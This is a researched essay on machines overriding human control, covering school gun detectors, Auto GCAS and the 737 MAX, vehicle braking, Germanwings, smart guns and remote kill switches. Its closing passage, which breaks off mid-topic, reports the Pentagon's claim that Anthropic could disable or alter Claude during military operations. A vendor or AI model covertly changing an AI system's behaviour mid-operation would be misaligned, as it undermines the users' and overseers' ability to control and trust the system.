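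The district said soon after the shooting that the system did raise an alarm later, when police came in with their weapons drawn. That detection was correct, but if the system had disabled the guns it detected, it would have disarmed the police after failing to disarm the attacker.

David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, has a more basic objection to these systems. According to Futurism, he told Ars Technica that he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification". People hear the shots and call for help, so an alert can save at most the time between the gun's appearance and the first shot. The objection is weaker against locks, because a lock would prevent the first shot.

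### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School, near Orlando. ZeroEyes also has people review images before it alerts a school, and they approved this one. The school went into lockdown and police came, but they found only the student with the instrument. The false alarm interrupted and frightened everyone in the building.

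ZeroEyes defended the alert by saying that the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle. A reviewer who is unsure about an image like that probably should pass it on, because a lockdown does much less harm than a missed rifle. This reasoning depends on the response doing little harm. If the alert had locked the gun of an officer running to a real attack elsewhere in the building, the same caution could have led to deaths. A lock that applied only to the student's suspected weapon would have had no effect, because the object was a clarinet.

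### Walk-through scanners

After the Nashville shooting, the district installed scanners from Evolv Technology at Antioch. People walk between two pillars whose sensors pick up metal objects, and software classifies the objects by features such as shape. Evolv scanners can find a gun under a coat, which a camera can't. Their alarm rate is also easier to calculate than a camera's, because an operator can count everyone who walks through.

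New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. According to the police department's figures, 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms (about 4.3 percent of scans) and found 12 knives but no guns. If every knife counts as a weapon, about 9 percent of the 130 alarms were correct. The police did not say how many of the knives were illegal. They also did not search everyone who passed without an alarm, so the figures can't be used to calculate how often the scanners missed weapons.

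| System | What its operators counted | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software before human review, Baltimore County | Objects flagged on school cameras | Under 0.04% needed the police |
| Omnilert's alerts after its own staff had reviewed them, Baltimore County | Thousands of alerts in two years | Under 1% needed the police |
| Evolv scanners, New York subway | 130 alarms in 2,749 scans | 9% found a knife, 0% a gun |

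A passenger wrongly flagged by a scanner loses a minute while an officer looks in his bag. A lock that wrongly stopped 4.3 percent of lawful shots at people would do much more harm. In the earlier example with one expected death per attack, the lock would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented.

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that it had exaggerated its scanners' ability to detect weapons and to ignore harmless objects such as laptops and water bottles. In its main example, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner at a school in October 2022 and stabbed another student with it. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and let some school customers cancel their contracts.

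The school could catch more knives only by stopping far more innocent students, even though a knife has a fixed shape and the sensors were a few feet away in a narrow passage. Software trying to judge a stranger's purpose through a rifle's camera would have none of those advantages.

### What the counts leave out

All of these figures concern false alarms. Measuring how often the systems miss a gun would require knowing how many guns were there, including those nobody found. Vendors publish few rates for false alarms or misses, and the inspector general's rates became public only because people complained about the county's system.

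Maryland has ordered a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the first year was for documenting which detection systems schools use. The published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so parents can't use them to compare one district's errors with another's.

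Real attacks are too rare to establish a system's detection rate. Suppose a system had faced ten school shootings and detected the gun every time. Its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent, because a system with that rate would detect ten out of ten about one time in twenty ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The system would need 59 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of guns. No vendor has a record like that, and a single miss, as in Nashville, is weak evidence about the overall rate.

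Staged tests could measure how often these systems make mistakes. Actors could carry real or replica guns past the cameras hundreds of times, at different distances and in different light. An evaluator independent of the vendor could include half-hidden pistols, crisp packets and clarinets, and publish every mistake. Such tests would work well for detecting objects but less well for detecting intent, since an actor pretending to be an attacker may not behave like one.

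### Drones that confront attackers

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Texas, keeps small drones inside schools, ready to distract an attacker, fire pepper projectiles at him or ram him. Once a school raises the alarm, the company's human pilots fly the drones remotely and use the onboard cameras to find the attacker. Florida has funded a trial of the system.

The pilot, not software, therefore decides whom to attack. The drone acts like a guard, but without putting a guard's life at risk. This isn't a machine override in the usual sense, because the drone follows its pilot's commands and leaves the attacker's gun working.

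Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a similar plan in June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It too intended human operators to control its Taser-armed drones. Most members of its AI ethics board resigned in protest, partly over the surveillance the plan would require, and Axon paused the project.

A human pilot has a better chance than a gun detector of telling an attacker from a defender, because he can watch what people do and listen to someone at the scene. But he can still get it wrong. Florida lets some trained school employees carry guns, so the first armed adult a pilot sees in a corridor might be one of them looking for the attacker. If the pilot fires pepper at her, he may blind the only person who could stop the shooting.

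## The field record of cars and aircraft that take control

Some fighter jets take control from their pilots for a few seconds when they are about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began installing the software that does this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in F-16s in September 2014. It takes full control and has a good record. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that could act against its pilots' commands, and that software contributed to two crashes within five months.

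### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots can black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that such crashes caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots often got warnings so early that they ignored them or switched them off.

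Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the computer keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately, and compares that path with the highest ground ahead. If the path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. It then returns control to the pilot.

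NASA's project manager for the system listed its design criteria in order of priority (Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*):

1. Do no harm. The system moves the aircraft only if there is reasonable certainty that this won't make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions is the collision avoidance system's last priority. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, shows how this works in practice. For example, the software shuts itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up might fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot is then no worse off than in an F-16 without the system. This order of priorities amounts to choosing a large $w$ in the threshold formula.

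The second priority explains why the system waits so long. Test pilots dived at the ground from many angles, and the engineers found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS acts when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for the pilot to recover unaided. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then, so the system can avoid interfering with him without inferring his intent.

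Before the system takes control, arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and he hears a warning. He can override the takeover or disable the system. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, testers at first wanted pilots to be able to override it at any time, but changed their view when an aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override. A conscious pilot usually has good reason to help the system. The first pilot it saved also pulled back on the stick and reached seven g, so he recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the computer would have alone.

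### Counting saves and mistakes

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the ground collision avoidance system, which the company developed with the Air Force and NASA, has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli branch announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system and said it had saved at least that many. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The true total may be higher than any of these, because Lockheed Martin's page is old enough to describe June 2019 as in the future.

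The FAA VAIL Project also says that the F-16 has had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years since the system was installed. That claim must apply only to aircraft with a working system, or exclude some kinds of flying, because a Thunderbirds display pilot died in April 2018 when his F-16 hit the ground during a practice flight in Nevada. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* found that he had not tried to eject.

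The number of unnecessary takeovers matters just as much for a gun lock, and it is harder to find. Air Combat Command says testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Even with that many successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 560. The tests were also mostly deliberate dives at the ground, so they are better evidence that the recovery works than of how rarely it starts when nobody needs it.

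Pilots' reactions offer some indirect evidence, since pilots had switched off earlier systems that bothered them. Skoog told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first but completely reversed their opinion within weeks of its introduction. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install the system on two more types of aircraft.

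### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and the position of the new engines could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push it down. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

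On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta, Indonesia, with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with switches on his control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

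A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before Flight 610. They flipped two cut-out switches that disconnect the motor that moves the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. The pilots of Flight 610 had the same switches. But Boeing had not described MCAS in its pilot manuals, and the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings.

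The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. When a sensor failed just after take-off on 10 March 2019, they used the cut-out switches. That stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric controls they needed to undo what MCAS had done. They tried to move the tail with a hand wheel, but it was too hard to turn at their speed. When they reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

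### What the investigators found

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the use of a single sensor, the lack of guidance for pilots and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within three seconds. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

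| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A predicted collision with the ground | A high reading from one sensor |
| What happens if the data are unreliable | It shuts itself off | It carries on, without checking the other sensor |
| How long it acts | One recovery, then the pilot has control | Repeatedly, for as long as the reading stays high |
| What happens if the pilot pulls back | The aircraft recovers faster | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |
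| What the pilot is told | A display and a sound announce the takeover | Nothing identifies MCAS as the cause |
| What cancelling it costs | The protection | The protection and the electric controls for the tail |

The most important difference is probably the response to unreliable data. Both crashes began with one bad sensor while the other worked, so comparing the two sensors would have prevented the crashes. Better information for pilots would not have been enough, since the Ethiopian crew knew which switches to use and still lost control. The crew's own actions also mattered, because they had left the engines near take-off power. The US safety board complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew. Awad and colleagues used fictional stories to study this kind of dispute over who is to blame when control is shared.

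The US aviation regulator let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS in three ways that made it much more like Auto GCAS. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

A gun lock could copy all three, but only the first has an obvious benefit. A second camera would serve as a backup if the first broke, but it would not help the software judge the user's purpose.

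### Lorries and cars as weapons

On 19 December 2016, Anis Amri drove a stolen Scania lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin. Twelve people died in the attack, including the lorry's Polish driver, whom Amri had shot. According to DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016), German media found that the lorry stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic braking system sensed a collision. If this is right, the system overrode Amri's control of the lorry and probably saved lives.

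The evidence is weaker than many headlines suggested. The account came from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR. FOX61 says they relied on an unnamed government source, while IBTimes UK's *Automatic braking system may have saved lives during Berlin Christmas market attack* attributes the claim to a government spokesperson. Reuters' *Automatic brakes installed in truck used in Berlin attack prevented more deaths* said it was unclear whether this lorry had the system. An earlier theory, that the Polish driver had fought Amri for the wheel, became much less likely when forensic tests showed he had been shot hours before.

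DW compares Berlin with the Nice attack five months earlier, in which a lorry killed more than 80 people. That lorry travelled for more than a mile, but the crowds and route were also different, so nobody can attribute the difference in deaths to the brakes.

The European Union had required automatic brakes on new lorries to reduce rear-end crashes. The brakes did not have to detect Amri's purpose, because a lorry about to hit something should normally stop, no matter who is driving. But the brakes on his lorry reportedly engaged only after a collision, when people had already been hit.

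Scania said that a driver could override the brakes, and drivers can still override such systems today. UN Regulation No. 152, which sets the standard for automatic braking in cars in Europe and many other countries, requires that drivers be able to interrupt the braking, for example by a "kick-down" (pressing the accelerator to the floor). The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019) also requires that drivers be able to override it. So in many current cars, pressing the accelerator hard enough cancels the braking, although the details vary by model.

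This is a serious weakness against an attacker, who is likely to have his foot on the accelerator anyway and could cancel the automatic braking without knowing it exists. If the Berlin reports are right, Amri didn't cancel it, perhaps because he was unfamiliar with the lorry. In the earlier model, almost every attacker presses the cancel button, but Berlin suggests some will not. One attack is weak evidence, though, and later attackers could have read the news coverage.

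The Magdeburg attack of 20 December 2024 shows that newer cars can still be used as weapons. Taleb al-Abdulmohsen drove a rented BMW for several hundred metres through the city's Christmas market, killing six people and injuring more than 300. There is no known official finding on whether the car's automatic brakes activated or he overrode them. According to BMW's handbooks, drivers can interrupt automatic braking by pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel, so the brakes could have worked as designed and still failed to stop him.

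Drivers would sometimes be in danger if manufacturers removed the override. In 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Teslas after 354 complaints about sudden braking, often with nothing in the way. A driver whose car brakes for no reason on a motorway needs to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind. A driver may also have to push through a barrier on a railway crossing, or past people who have surrounded the car to attack her. The last case is close to the defender's, because a sensor would detect a person in front of a car about to move.

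Limiting speed where nobody should drive fast avoids much of this problem. After a lorry attack in Stockholm in 2017, Swedish authorities tested geofencing, in which a vehicle's software uses its location to apply local rules. A lorry that can only move slowly on a pedestrian street is much less effective as a weapon, and a false activation would rarely leave anyone trapped on a motorway.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

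On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus, Andreas Lubitz, waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then locked the door. He set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the aircraft crashed into the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot worked as designed, and the ground-collision alarm repeated its "pull up" warning until impact.

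Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The door had a keypad that let crew members enter in an emergency, but someone inside could block it. The designers had to decide who would control the door if the people inside and outside disagreed, and they chose the person inside. This was sensible for keeping out hijackers but disastrous when the person inside was Lubitz.

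An autopilot that pilots can't cancel could have prevented the crash. Like Auto GCAS, it would have needed only the aircraft's position and path, because there is no good reason to fly a properly working airliner into a mountain. A system Boeing patented in 2006 would go further by flying the aircraft to a landing site, and nobody on board could switch it off once it was activated.

Landing technology has since improved. AIN (2026) describes the first real use of Garmin's Autoland, in December 2025. After a small aircraft lost cabin pressure, Autoland took over and landed it in Colorado. The pilots were conscious but chose to leave the system on.

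The strongest argument against removing the pilots' override is that software and sensors fail. If the Lion Air crew had been unable to cancel MCAS, they would have had less chance of saving the aircraft. Pilots also have to do things that a designer may not have expected. In January 2009, a US Airways crew landed an Airbus on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. A system designed to allow landings only on runways might have pulled the nose up, and without engine power the aircraft could have stalled and fallen.

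Someone on the ground could hold the override instead. In April 2015, the head of Germany's air traffic control organisation suggested that controllers might one day take over an airliner in an emergency. They would have had far more time during Lubitz's ten-minute descent than the dispatcher has in the car park. But the German pilots' union objected that this would give outsiders a way to seize an aircraft. A hacker who got into such a system could threaten many more flights than a single pilot like Lubitz could.

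An autopilot that can't be switched off might not stop a determined pilot, because he could shut off the fuel to the engines. To prevent this, engineers would also have to remove the fuel control, but crews need it if an engine catches fire. A narrower protection, in which the autopilot refuses a target altitude below the surrounding ground, seems better and would probably cause few problems. But Lubitz could still have switched off the autopilot and flown by hand.

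It would have been harder to detect his intentions earlier. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that he had briefly selected 100 feet several times on the outbound flight that morning, after air traffic control had cleared the aircraft to descend. In hindsight this looks like a rehearsal, but at the time it would have looked like a mistake. The BEA's recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how to help pilots who fear losing their income if they admit they are ill.

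### The drunk-driving mandate

Congress has ordered a machine override for nearly every new American car. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021) told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require technology that stops impaired people from driving. A car could comply by monitoring how the driver performs, measuring whether the driver's blood-alcohol concentration has reached the legal limit of 0.08 percent, or doing both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit" driving. The detection must be passive, so the car can't require the driver to blow into a tube.

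The death toll makes a strong case for the law. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all US road deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the main campaign group behind the law, says in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology already exists, but NHTSA's reviews found no commercially available system that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

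The low base rate is a problem here too. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips and 127 million episodes of drunk driving a year, so only about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. It warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers the car stops and drunk drivers it fails to stop. The agency knows of no technology claimed to be nearly that accurate.

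NHTSA doesn't explain how it reached its range, and a simple calculation gives a higher figure. If the system wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of sober trips, that would be about 227 million trips a year, or roughly one for every licensed driver. It would correctly stop about 127 million, so just over a third of its stops would be correct.

That could still save many lives, because most people whose cars refuse to start can wait or call a taxi. NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a cause of 94 percent of crashes involving drivers over the limit. If the technology prevented that share of the 12,429 deaths, it would save about 11,700 people a year. It would then prevent more deaths than it caused as long as fewer than about one false stop in 19,000 led to a death. With 99 percent accuracy, each driver would have about ten false stops a year, and the break-even rate would be about one death in 195,000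 false stops. Drivers would probably demand a way to turn the system off long before false stops caused as many deaths as the technology prevented.

Some correct detections could also be dangerous. A woman fleeing a partner who threatens her might have drunk three glasses of wine before she gets in her car. The sensor would correctly detect that she is over the limit, but stopping the car could get her killed. A blood alcohol reading doesn't show whether she has a good reason to drive.

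NHTSA is also unsure what a car should do if it detects mid-drive that its driver is drunk. Preventing the car from setting off is probably effective, but stopping it in its lane once it is moving could cause a crash.

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule but allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. By February 2026 it had still not proposed a standard, and no proposal is known to have followed. Its remaining concerns included privacy, hacking and the lack of an objective test. (It has built a device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a suitable sensor to try it on.)

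Opponents have tried to stop the rule. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* argues that Congress has required technology that doesn't exist and that cheaper measures would work better. In January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off funding for the rule, according to Hoodline (2026). The mandate remains law but does not yet affect drivers.

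### Lessons for guns

The systems that work best respond to something measurable. An F-16's speed, height and direction are enough to show that it is about to hit the ground, whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or suicidal. A gun lock instead has to infer what the user intends to do with the gun.

Waiting until the last moment is much less useful for software that can override a shooter than for software that can override a fighter pilot. As an F-16 gets closer to the ground, fewer innocent explanations remain for its dive. A finger tightening on a trigger shows that the person means to fire, which is true of both attackers and defenders.

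The rule of doing nothing when the data are unreliable would also apply to guns, and it would prevent many false lock-outs. But the software could rarely determine the user's purpose with confidence, so the gun would still work in most of the cases that matter. The lock would do little harm and probably little good, except when the evidence is overwhelming, such as when a man keeps firing at people who are running away.

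The pilot's override carries over even less well, because almost every F-16 pilot wants to survive, whereas a mass shooter wants the shot.

A weapon can be built to block a shot when the gun's position and direction are enough to show that the shot is wrong. Some bombers in the Second World War had gun turrets with interrupters that stopped the guns from firing when they pointed at the aircraft's own tail. The interrupters did not have to detect whether the gunner was aiming at an enemy fighter, because hitting the tail was unacceptable whatever the target. A modern rifle could have a similar block for a few fixed directions or places, such as a firing range where nobody should shoot behind the line. The block would prevent some accidents at the range but would have no effect in the car park.

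## Personalised guns and remote disabling: who controls the lock

A personalised gun checks who is holding it, not what they intend to do. But whoever decides which people the lock accepts has power over the user, and could exercise it from far away if the lock has a radio link.

### From a watch to a fingerprint

The German company Armatix designed the iP1, a small .22-calibre pistol, in 2006. According to Fortune (2015), it fired only within 10 inches of a special watch, which the owner activated with a five-digit PIN for up to eight hours. Because the pistol detected only the watch, anyone who grabbed the gun while standing close enough to the owner could fire it, and an owner who fired using only the hand without the watch might find it locked.

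Two newer pistols check the user's body instead. Biofire, which Kai Kloepfer later founded, sells one with a fingerprint sensor in the grip and an infrared face sensor at the back. Either sensor can unlock it, as Luke C. explains in *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* reports that green lights come on when the pistol recognises its user and go off when he puts it down. The other, Lodestar's LNK9, launched in March 2026. Its owner can add and remove users through a phone app over Bluetooth, according to The Firearm Blog's *Lodestar Launches LNK9 9mm Smart Pistol With Biometric Access*.

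A fingerprint reader compares each new scan with the stored prints and unlocks the gun if one is close enough. Wet or dirty hands give a worse scan, so the gun may not unlock for its owner. Engineers can set the reader to accept a looser match, but the gun will then unlock for more strangers. Storing more prints also makes it more likely that a stranger's finger will match one. If that finger had a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching any one print, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one of the fifty that an LNK9 can hold. That risk is probably acceptable if the lock is meant to stop children and thieves from firing the gun.

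A second sensor helps a lot if the two fail for different reasons. If each failed independently on 2 percent of attempts, both would fail on only one attempt in 2,500. But on a cold night, gloves and a scarf could block both. The LNK9's PIN doesn't depend on a clean finger, but typing it takes time that a defender may not have.

### When the battery runs out

Designers also have to choose what the gun does without power. If it stays locked, an owner with a flat battery can't fire it, but if it unlocks, a thief can fire it by taking the battery out. Biofire's pistol has an electronic trigger, so it can't fire without power.

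Warning lights are supposed to prevent this. Women's Outdoor News (2026) lists the LNK9's signals, which include flashing white for an error and flashing pink for a failed authentication. Flashing red can mean either that the pistol is unlocked or that the battery is low. On the iP1, red meant safe and green meant ready to fire. An owner who switched between these pistols would have to unlearn the colours and might misread them in an emergency.

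### Failure rates

Makers have published very little about how often their locks fail. The National Institute of Justice's *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* reports an expected, not measured, failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the Intelligun, a fingerprint lock for a .45-calibre pistol. To show with 95 percent confidence that the lock fails no more often than that, testers would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

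Ordinary guns also fail. PolitiFact says that people often put the mechanical failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and closer to 1 in 10,000 for military weapons. If the Intelligun's figure was right, the lock would have added little to the owner's existing risk of a gun failure.

The evidence on the iP1's reliability is contradictory. Robert Spitzer, a political scientist, told PolitiFact that it had passed California's reliability test, which allows six failures in 600 shots. That standard is lenient, since a pistol that failed on average once in every 100 shots would pass about six times in ten. Reviewers for a National Rifle Association (NRA) publication commonly got three or four misfires from a ten-round magazine, according to Pew Pew Tactical. The NRA campaigns against smart-gun mandates, so its publication was not a neutral tester, but reviewers are unlikely to be mistaken about whether a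 gun fired. Neither figure separates mechanical misfires from failures to detect the watch.

Kloepfer told an interviewer that Biofire would release its biometric failure rate before customers had to pay (*Emily Post News' Smart Gun CEO*). Biometric Update reported that the company had not done so when it began taking orders. Kloepfer has described tests in heat, cold, water and mud, but without giving results. Lodestar's co-founder Ginger Chandler calls the LNK9 "as secure as it is reliable" in *Lodestar’s Fingerprint-Activated LNK9 Handgun Boosts Security without Compromising Privacy* (2026). No published failure rate is known for either company's gun. Buyers need to know how often the pistol fails to unlock on the first try for a frightened person who has just woken up, and that rate is probably worse than any measured at a firing range.

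### Deaths an identity lock could prevent

Jon Vernick and colleagues (2003), in *Unintentional and Undetermined Firearm Related Deaths*, examined 117 gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee that were accidental or had an unclear cause. They judged that personalised guns would have prevented 43 of them, or 37 percent. The United States had about 1,000 deaths of these kinds in 2021. If the same share still applied and every gun were personalised, roughly 370 lives would be saved a year, equal to less than 1 percent of all American gun deaths.

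The estimate leaves out killings with stolen guns and suicides by teenagers who use a parent's gun. The teenage suicides could be important. In a 2021 study cited by Popular Science's *Startup claims biometric scanning can make a 'secure' gun*, over a third of adolescents said they could get hold of a loaded gun at home in under five minutes. Nearly a quarter said they could even when the gun was in a locked cabinet or safe. But suicides made up 54 percent of gun deaths in 2021, and the lock won't stop adults who use their own guns, because they will pass its check.

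A personalised gun would also unlock for most mass shooters. Jillian Peterson and James Densley built a database of American mass shootings from 1966 to 2019, and found that 77 percent of the attackers had bought at least some of their guns legally. The man who killed 23 people at the El Paso Walmart in 2019 bought his rifle legally, so a fingerprint reader would have unlocked it for him.

School shooters are different, because more than 80 percent of those in the database had taken guns from family members. An identity lock might have stopped some of them, depending on whom the parents had authorised. The Sandy Hook attacker used his mother's rifle, but she had taken him to shooting ranges, so she might well have stored his fingerprint in the lock.

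### New Jersey's mandate

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 tried to force the technology onto the market. It required all handguns sold by dealers in the state to be personalised, starting three years after officials determined that such guns were available in shops. The police were exempt.

The law gave opponents a reason to stop the first sale anywhere in the country. In 2014, shops in California and Maryland backed away from selling the iP1 after protests, and Fortune reports that the last two dealers who tried to sell it had faced death threats. That November, New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the iP1 didn't count as a personalised handgun, because anyone near the watch could fire it. Selling it would therefore not have triggered the mandate.

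In 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with a much weaker rule. Once officials approve a model, every gun retailer must stock at least one personalised handgun and put up a sign about its features. Kloepfer still said he would not submit Biofire's pistol to the state for review. According to Biometric Update, the old law is one of the main reasons the industry treats smart guns as politically dangerous.

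New Jersey's 2002 mandate explains only part of the hostility to smart guns. Gun owners had already boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, after it promised the Clinton administration that it would develop them. But the mandate gave people a reason to fight a product they could otherwise have ignored. A legislature that wanted locks to block a gun depending on the user's purpose should expect at least as much resistance, since those locks could stop owners from firing their own guns.

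### Why buyers don't want a remote switch

Lodestar advertises that its LNK9 pistol has no cloud authentication or remote disabling. The pistol stores fingerprints locally. Some of the appeal is practical, because a gun that had to reach a server might not unlock in a cellar or during a power cut.

Buyers also worry about who would control a remote lock. A maker could go bankrupt or give in to political pressure, and a future government could order it to switch off every pistol in a city. The NRA magazine's reviewers worried most about a "kill switch" in the iP1 that could let someone else disable it. Boise Gun Club says researchers have compromised smart weapons.

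Without the switch, Lodestar could not disable an LNK9 even if a friend of the owner called to say that he was driving to a supermarket to kill people. Most buyers would accept this drawback, since they expect to use the pistol for defence.

### Locks that check the place or the aim

A location lock lets a gun fire only in certain places, such as its owner's home. The inventor John Martin proposed one in 1984. In a later version of his design, the gun had to lie still for a long time, such as 24 hours, and would then fire only for a few minutes after someone picked it up. Other designs use satellite positioning or a radio transmitter fixed in the house. Martin's idea got as far as a demonstration model in 1989, but nobody has sold such a gun commercially.

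This lock would stop the attacker in the supermarket car park without any need to judge his purpose, but it would also stop the defender. In the bedroom example, it would let the woman fire at her violent partner, or let him fire at her if he owned the gun. It also would not stop every mass shooter. The gunman who killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017 fired from a hotel room he had occupied for days, so a gun with Martin's timer could have been ready to fire.

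The SMASH rifle sight checks the aim and holds back the trigger until a shot is likely to hit. The soldier picks a target on the display, and the computer tracks it, allowing for distance, wind and movement. The sight overrides the soldier only on when to fire, after he has chosen whom or what to hit. Its camera also records each shooting, which could help an investigator.

Armatix offered a related module for the iP1 that let the pistol fire only towards a permitted target. That could make sense at a shooting range, where the target stays in one place and someone can mark it in advance.

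### Tractors, cars and satellites

In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. A businessman familiar with the theft told CNN that the troops moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't use it because someone had locked it remotely. He said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

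This is remote disabling at its best, because the dealer knew the machines were stolen, had days to act, and put nobody in danger by stopping a parked combine harvester. In *About Those Kill-Switched Ukrainian Tractors* (2022), the writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that the same switch can disable machines that farmers have paid for. A hacker or a hostile government could use it at harvest time.

American car lenders have used such a switch against their own customers. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a lender had remotely disabled a Las Vegas woman's van when she was three days behind on a payment. The van would not start when her daughter had a high fever and needed to get to hospital. The lender had no way of knowing this, just as a company that locked a pistol over a missed payment or a mistaken theft report would not know whether the owner was facing an intruder.

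General Motors' OnStar service can slow a stolen car remotely on request, but only after the police confirm that they have the car in sight and that slowing it is safe. The car loses power gradually, and the driver can still steer and brake. A gun can't be disabled gradually in this way, because it either fires or doesn't.

In war, a supplier's power to cut off a service can affect thousands of people. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink satellite coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive, and that Ukrainian troops lost communications. It cited three people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

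### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having that kind of power over its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon had asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

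Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon repeated the claim in a court filing that month, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

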